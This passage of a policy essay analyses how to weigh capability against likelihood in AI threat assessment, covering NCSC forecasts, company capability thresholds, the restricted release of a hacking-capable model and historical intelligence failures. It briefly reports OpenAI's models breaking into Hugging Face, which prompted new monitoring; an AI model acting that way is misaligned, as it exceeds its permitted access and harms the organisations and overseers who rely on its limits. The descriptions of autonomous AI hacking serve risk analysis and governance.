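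Analysts can answer the complaint about precision by giving a range. "Between 10% and 40%, with a best estimate of 20%" shows that the evidence is weak and conveys more than "unlikely". The range should come with a best estimate, because a reader who has to decide whether a safeguard is worth its cost needs one. An analyst who always writes "between 1% and 99%" will almost never be wrong, but the range will almost never help the reader. The British scale already consists of ranges, so the general objection to figures doesn't justify leaving those ranges out of the text.

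Kent conceded to his opponents, whom he called the poets, that some readers will take away only a general impression however carefully the analyst writes. That is a reason to put the most important judgement first and in plain terms, but doing so doesn't help readers who want the odds.

### The NCSC's assessment of May 2025

On 7 May 2025 the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, published *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, a forecast of what AI would do for hackers. Most of its judgements include a term from the official scale, which makes the forecast much easier to check than most writing about AI. The report doesn't include confidence ratings, so readers can't tell which judgements have strong intelligence behind them.

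| Judgement | Kind | Stated probability | Record to December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI tools will make attackers better at exploiting known flaws by 2027 | Capability | Almost certain (at least 95%) | Correct |
| Criminals will use AI more by 2027 | Likelihood | Highly likely (80–90%) | Correct |
| AI will enhance existing methods rather than create new kinds of attack | Implications | Highly likely (80–90%) | Correct so far |
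| Someone will develop fully automated, advanced attacks from start to finish | Capability or likelihood | Unlikely (25–35%) | Done in tests, but use by attackers is unclear |
| Intrusions will become more frequent and intense because of AI | Implications | Almost certain (at least 95%) | Unsettled |
| Critical systems will become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027 if defences lag | Implications | Realistic possibility (40–50%) | No agreed measure |
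| Developers will put quick releases ahead of security | Likelihood | None ("there is a risk") | Can't be scored |

The correct judgements deserve only modest credit, because few people in May 2025 expected criminals to use AI less. The third judgement is more interesting because it could have been wrong. None of the cyberattacks that Anthropic described in September 2026 depended on a wholly new technique. Constantin (2026) reports in *NCSC annual review* that 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways, such as phishing or the misuse of valid accounts. This figure is consistent with the judgement but doesn't test it directly, because it covers attacks both with and without AI.

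The judgement about automated attacks has held up worst. The NCSC added, without giving a probability, that "skilled cyber actors will need to remain in the loop". Within 19 months, in December 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra took over AISI's hardest test network without human help. The network had no active defenders, but as a matter of capability the result still contradicts the claim that an attack needs a skilled person to guide it.

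The judgement remains open as a statement about what attackers will do. The public record doesn't clearly show a criminal or a state launching an advanced attack that AI carried out entirely by itself. The wording also fails the clairvoyance test, because "development" could mean building the ability or using it, and nobody has defined "advanced". Two sentences would have avoided the problem, one on whether a model would take over a specified test network by the end of 2027 and another on whether investigators would publicly report a real attack of that kind by the same date.

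Even a clear failure wouldn't prove that the analysts had judged badly, because one outcome is weak evidence against a forecast of about 30%. Evaluating the NCSC fairly would take dozens of scored judgements.

The analysts did warn that "technical surprise is likely", and a surprise followed. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and two later models exceeded even that trend. Over a year, the first rate multiplies the length of the tasks by 2.8 and the second by 5.9.

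The published incident counts aren't enough to settle the claim about more frequent and intense intrusions. Constantin reports that the NCSC rated 80 incidents as nationally significant in the year to August 2026. It had counted 204 in its previous annual review. The fall may reflect better defences, luck or a change in what the agency counts, and the totals leave out unreported attacks. The counts also can't show whether AI caused an increase, which is part of the judgement.

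The sentence about developers gives no probability. "There is a risk that" works like "could" or "may", so the sentence is true whether or not developers rush. The assessment has few sentences of this kind. A more typical one, from the January 2024 edition of NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, is that AI has the potential to generate malware that "could evade detection". A test could check this if it is read as a claim about capability, but it can't be scored as a forecast.

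The 2024 edition separates the three questions better in one table, which lists the intent, existing capability and expected uplift of three types of attacker, from leading states to novice criminals, and then the implications of each combination. The table's weakness is that it doesn't define its levels of uplift, which run from "minimal" through "moderate" and plain "uplift" to "significant".

### From "highly likely" to "will"

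In late 2026 the NCSC extended its projections to 2028 in a new edition, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*. According to Constantin, in its annual review, published at about the same time, the NCSC judged it highly likely that attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical national infrastructure by 2028. "Highly likely" means a probability of 80% to 90% on the British scale.

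The stated probability changed as the news spread. ABC News' *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026), an Associated Press story, begins by saying that the country "will likely face" such attacks, which would mean a probability of 55% to 75%. It then says they "could include" AI-powered malware for ransomware, which gives no probability. Its headline drops "likely" and says "will". The headline of NCSC's own press notice, *Cyber chief*, also drops the qualifier and describes the UK as "facing AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years".

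The story's "likely" is vague and also too low. The NCSC had put the probability of a ransomware attack with AI-powered malware at 80% or more. Every such attack is also an AI cyberattack, so an AI cyberattack must be at least as probable.

A reader could also mistake a judgement about a different event for a revision of an earlier one. According to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, the NCSC judged in June 2026 that attackers would "likely" use AI by 2028 to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale across critical infrastructure. November's "highly likely" isn't necessarily an increase, because one ransomware attack is enough to fulfil that judgement, while the June one requires attacks at scale. The NCSC could have held both views all along. ODNI asks American analysts to state whether a judgement has changed since the last report, and a sentence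 like that would have told readers whether the NCSC had changed its view.

The review also separates judgements about capability from judgements about intent, which headlines tend to merge. Constantin reports that it describes China as the state best placed to use AI against critical infrastructure, and as highly likely to have the intent to do so. Together, capability and intent make an attack more probable, but a highly likely intent doesn't mean that an attack is highly likely, since a state may want the option of an attack for years and never use it.

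## Should a decision rest on capability or on likelihood?

A government has to decide whether to pay for stronger defences when it knows that a hostile state could cut off its electricity but may never choose to. An AI company has the same problem when tests show that its new model could help people break into hospital computer systems. If either acts on capability alone, it may spend heavily to stop an attack that nobody was going to attempt, but if it waits for evidence that an attack is likely, it may not have time to prevent it.

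### The case for acting on capability

Attackers hide their intentions and can change them faster than defenders can respond. A gang that has never attacked a hospital can decide to target one in an afternoon, while the hospital may need a year to replace its old computers. AI companies are also badly placed to judge intent. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments hold the intelligence on hostile groups. A company that waits for proof of intent will therefore seldom see the evidence it needs.

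A company also can't recall a model once people have copied its weights. Suppose releasing the weights would be worth $30 million to users, and offering the model only on the company's own computers would be worth $20 million. If gangs take up the model, they do $500 million of damage with the open version but only $50 million with the hosted one, because the company notices and cuts them off. If the probability that gangs take it up is *p*, the open release is worth 30 − 500*p* and the hosted one 20 − 50*p*, in millions of dollars. Hosting is better if *p* is above about 2.2%, so the company needs only a rough idea of likelihood to choose.

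Developers can test capability before release, but most evidence about likelihood, such as closed accounts and police reports, comes from the behaviour of people who already have the model.

### Thresholds in company policies

Many AI companies have promised to add safeguards when a model reaches a stated level of capability, which they call a capability threshold. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023 and 11 other companies have adopted similar ones. The policies served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

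OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability levels, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI doesn't release a model that has reached "High" before sufficiently reducing the associated risks. At "Critical", it also requires safeguards during development. GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach "Critical". OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that on 6 August 2026, before Astra's release, the company concluded that it could not rule out critical hacking ability. By 1 September it had enough evidence to confirm the rating. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that a model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. The definition doesn't depend on whether anyone wants to attack those systems.

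The safeguards were a large burden on OpenAI, which paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20% of computing power. OpenAI was also responding to its models' break-in at Hugging Face, so the capability finding wasn't the only reason for this burden.

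Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose current version took effect in July, has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, and the others concern the automation of research and AI systems that pursue harmful ends. A model crosses the lower weapons threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to obtain and use a weapon that could do catastrophic damage. It crosses the higher one if it can replace the few hundred or so specialists whose expertise a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon at least as harmful as COVID-19.

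For the higher threshold, Anthropic suggests comparing the team with one that has only the best AI models of 2023. This fixed comparison prevents a developer from dismissing each new model as only slightly better than the last. The word "significantly" in the lower threshold is less precise. Righetti's proposed threshold, a gain of ten percentage points in a laboratory trial, would be easier to check.

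Neither weapons threshold mentions how likely anyone is to attempt an attack, but Anthropic does consider likelihood when it assesses which safeguards are sufficient. At the lower threshold, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that individuals and small teams "will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm". It also publishes reports on the risk that remains after its safeguards, and explains in them whether it thinks the benefits justify that risk. OpenAI also estimates how likely severe harm is with its safeguards in place, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* includes a separate step for deciding whether to accept a risk. In practice, both companies use capability to decide when to act and a judgement about risk to decide whether they have done enough.

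Since February 2026, Anthropic has also taken its rivals into account. Earlier versions of its policy committed it to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. Anthropic now treats its strictest measures as recommendations for the whole industry, because a pause by one careful company might leave AI development to careless ones. That could be true, but if every company reasons this way, none will pause. Koessler and colleagues warned in 2024 that each company might behave recklessly partly because it expected its competitors to. To address this, Anthropic requires approval from its board and an oversight trust if such reasoning plays a major part in a decision to go ahead.

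### The restriction of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's current policy has no threshold for hacking, yet hacking was the reason for its best-known restriction. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* reports that Claude Mythos Preview, which the company announced on 7 April 2026, had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic limited access to a few major technology companies through Project Glasswing, according to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*. This gave those companies a chance to repair their software before anyone else could use the model.

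The case for the restriction depends on the capability finding being right, not on an estimate of how many criminals would have used Mythos. Some critics suspected Anthropic of exaggerating Mythos’ capabilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence on how well the model finds flaws in software and how well it writes code that exploits them.

The evidence on exploits supports Anthropic. Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks and found that Mythos Preview was roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was only about three months ahead. Some critics saw little difference between the two because they used results from an early version of Mythos, which was much weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners.

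It is less clear how much better Mythos is at finding flaws. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on record in May was 262% above the 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for its models, so the organisations may have found more because they searched more. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

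Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) quotes a source who thought the model had still lowered the barrier to entry, because it could find more flaws with weaker instructions than earlier models could. A security chief at Cisco said the model's speed and accuracy help defenders decide which flaws to fix first.

This evidence supports a temporary restriction better than a permanent one. If other developers had kept to the trend, software suppliers would have had about seven months to prepare, though ordinary customers would have had to wait. Epoch AI also concludes that, if such abilities became widely available, organisations would probably have to fix flaws much faster to prevent a large increase in successful attacks. This judgement about implications is a stronger reason for the restriction than a benchmark score alone.

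### The case for considering likelihood

Koessler and colleagues argue that a capability threshold can be too strict if it ignores likelihood. Attackers may be unable to get the model, for example, or society may have strengthened its defences. They recommend that companies also define risk thresholds, which limit the likelihood and severity of harm directly. Other dangerous industries already use risk thresholds. British nuclear regulators consider an annual risk of death from a plant unacceptable for a member of the public if it is above one in 10,000, and broadly acceptable if below one in a million.

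Estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to be the only basis for a release decision, so Koessler and colleagues suggest an indirect method. A company chooses a risk threshold, works out what capability would push the risk past it, and then tests its models for that capability.

Suppose a company decides that a model may add no more than 0.1 percentage points to the annual probability of a deadly epidemic. Its analysts expect one attempted attack every 20 years, or 0.05 a year, and think a released virus would spread 20% of the time. A model that raised attackers' chance of making and releasing a virus by ten percentage points would add 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.001, or 0.1 percentage points. The company therefore sets its capability threshold at a ten-point gain.

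If the analysts had expected one attempt every 200 years, the threshold would have been a gain of 100 points, which no model could exceed. The capability threshold therefore depends heavily on an estimate of intent, and the top of Righetti's range for intent among biologists is 100 times the bottom. This uncertainty supports Koessler and colleagues' advice that risk thresholds should inform capability thresholds but not determine them.

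Even a rough risk threshold lets a company compare cyberattacks and epidemics in the same units, such as expected deaths. Choosing the threshold in advance also makes it harder for the company to decide later that whatever risk it has found is acceptable. But a threshold also gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators could check the estimates, or that companies could ask different assessors to judge different steps of an attack. They also consider regulators the most legitimate choice to set risk thresholds, because the public bears the risk.

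Likelihood also matters because governments have limited attention. An official who spends a month preparing for an AI-designed plague can't spend that month on attacks that terrorists are already planning. Warnings can also reinforce one another, because the more often people hear about a danger, the more plausible it seems, which leads to more warnings. Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein called this an availability cascade. An analyst who treats each warning as new evidence may be counting the same fear many times.

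The opinion article in Breaking Defense applies this concern to AI companies. It compares the San Bernardino attack, which killed 14 people, with the Paris attacks, which killed 130. The article attributes much of the difference to knowledge, planning and logistics, all of which AI could improve. It recommends that companies hire experts in conventional weapons and consider how likely each threat is as well as how severe.

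Conventional attacks are more likely, which is a good reason to study them but doesn't show that they deserve equal priority. If terrorists killed 5,000 people a year with guns and explosives, and AI made their attacks 20% deadlier, 1,000 more people would die each year. Righetti's central estimate of deaths from epidemics rises by 12,000 a year if AI crosses his thresholds. His figure is much less certain, but a company can't ignore it just because epidemics are rarer. Priority should also depend on what a safeguard can achieve. A filter on bomb-making advice may prevent few deaths if attackers can easily find the same advice elsewhere, though the article argues that easier access makes people more likely to use it.

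### Iraq, cyberterrorism and hijacked aircraft

Before the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, American and British intelligence agencies judged that Saddam Hussein had chemical and biological weapons. He had used chemical weapons in the 1980s and obstructed inspectors in the 1990s, so analysts had good reason to think he wanted them. But Iraq had destroyed its stockpiles in 1991, and investigators found none after the invasion.

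Official inquiries traced much of the error to assumptions about intent. In 2004 the US Senate's intelligence committee said analysts had collectively presumed that Iraq had an active and growing weapons programme, which led them to read ambiguous evidence as confirmation. For instance, the CIA thought Iraq was buying aluminium tubes to enrich uranium, although experts at the Department of Energy thought the tubes were more likely to be for rockets. A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb concluded in 2005 that analysts were "too wedded to their assumptions about Saddam's intentions". The analysts had in effect demanded proof that Iraq didn't have the weapons.

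Lord Butler's 2004 British review found that an earlier mistake had contributed to this one. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq's nuclear programme was more advanced than the agencies had believed, and analysts' fear of underestimating Iraq again influenced later assessments. Sir John Chilcot's inquiry reported in 2016 that Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee had never examined the possibility that Iraq no longer had the weapons. An analyst could make the same error with AI by assuming that a hostile state has a secret hacking model because it would clearly want one.

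Warnings of cyberterrorism relied too much on capability. In 2009 President Barack Obama said that terrorist groups had spoken of wanting to launch a cyberattack on the United States, and called such an attack "a weapon of mass disruption". In 2012 his defence secretary, Leon Panetta, warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbor". Destructive cyberattacks were clearly possible, since states have carried them out, but nobody has confidently attributed one to a terrorist organisation. Terrorists have continued to use simpler methods, as in Nice in July 2016, when a man drove a lorry into a crowd and killed 86 people.

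The absence of an attack is strong evidence only against the more alarming forecasts. If the annual probability had been 20% from 2009 onwards, the chance of 17 years without an attack would have been about 2%. If the annual probability had been 2%, that chance would have been 71%. Money spent on protecting power grids wasn't necessarily wasted, because the same defences work against states and criminals.

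The attacks of 11 September 2001 show the opposite error. According to the 9/11 Commission's 2004 report, analysts at the US Federal Aviation Administration considered in August 1999 whether Osama bin Laden's followers might carry out a suicide hijacking. They judged it unlikely because it would give the hijackers no chance to bargain for the release of prisoners. One official said that the plan for handling hijackings did not include suicide attacks. Airlines trained crews to cooperate, because experience suggested that long hijackings tended to end peacefully.

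Past hijackings were the wrong basis for estimating the likelihood of the September 11 attacks, which killed nearly 3,000 people, because these hijackers planned to die. The 19 hijackers took over four aircraft with simple weapons, and some had learned to fly at ordinary flight schools. Analysts who considered only what such a group could do would have found few obstacles to the attacks.

These cases called for different kinds of assessment. Analysts of Iraq needed better evidence of capability. Officials worried about cyberterrorism needed to ask why terrorists would prefer it to an attack with a lorry. Aviation officials needed to give more weight to an attack that was easy to carry out, even though it didn't fit the pattern of earlier hijackings.

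### When a capability finding is enough

The response to the 2001 attacks also shows that a threat can justify one safeguard but not another. Mark Stewart and John Mueller estimated in 2008 that hardened cockpit doors cost $800,000 for each life they saved, while federal air marshals cost $180 million. A simple rule makes this kind of comparison possible. A safeguard is worth its cost if

cost < fall in probability × loss

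The fall in probability is the chance that someone attempts an attack, multiplied by how much the safeguard reduces the attempt's chance of success.

Suppose a gang may make one attempt this year to disable a hospital network with the help of an AI model, and that success would cause $200 million of damage. The model's developer is considering three safeguards, each of which would cut the gang's chance of success from 45% to 20%. If the attempt were certain, each safeguard would prevent an average of $50 million in damage (0.25 × $200 million). A safeguard breaks even when the chance of an attempt equals its cost divided by $50 million.

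| Invented safeguard | Cost this year | Worth its cost if the chance of an attempt is above |
|---|---|---|
| An automatic filter on requests | $100,000 | 0.2% |
| Staff who investigate suspicious accounts | $5 million | 10% |
| Withholding the model from all customers | $80 million, mostly in lost benefits | 160%, which is impossible |

If analysts can say only that the chance of an attempt is between 2% and 40%, the developer should add the filter and shouldn't withhold the model. No value in that range would change either choice, so the capability finding and the estimated damage are enough to make both. The decision about staff, however, needs a better estimate of likelihood. A reliable finding that the model doesn't help attackers can also be enough to decide against a safeguard, since the safeguard would achieve nothing.

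A safeguard is worth less if attackers can switch to another model. If 60% of the gangs it would stop could get the same help from an open-weight model, the safeguard reduces the chance of success by only ten percentage points. Hiring the staff is then worth the cost only if the chance of an attempt is above 25%.

Some regulators deliberately favour safety. Koessler and colleagues describe a British principle that requires organisations to keep reducing a risk until the cost of doing more is "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. If "grossly disproportionate" meant more than three times the benefit, the developer in the original example would have to hire the staff whenever the chance of an attempt was above about 3.3%. Critics say the principle is vague and can discourage innovation, but it suits cases where underestimating a risk would be much worse than overestimating it.

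### Matching the assessment to the decision

Amodei (2026) observes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people can misuse a model depends on its safeguards and how the developer tests them. A company that plans to host a model should therefore test it both with and without its safeguards. For an open-weight release, the results without safeguards matter most.

Police need evidence about intent. If a million people could carry out an attack and only three want to, knowing who is capable barely narrows the search. Breaking Defense recommends that AI companies work with law enforcement to identify accounts used for illicit purposes, even if the conversations don't clearly break the rules. This could reveal plans early, but it could also expose many innocent users to suspicion, so police would need some sign of intent besides technical questions.

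| Decision | Assessment it needs most | When something else is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to release a model | Capability, especially if the company will publish the weights | Likelihood and implications, if the release would also bring large benefits |
| Which safeguards to add | Capability, if the safeguard is cheap and the possible loss is large | Likelihood, if the safeguard is expensive or blocks many legitimate users |
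| Whom the police should investigate | Likelihood, based mainly on evidence of intent | Capability, to decide which suspects are most urgent |
| How to divide public spending | Likelihood and severity, in the same units for every threat | Implications, if protecting one target would send attackers to another |
| What the law should require | Capability, to define which models the law covers | Likelihood, to decide how strict to be, and implications, to anticipate how companies and attackers will respond |
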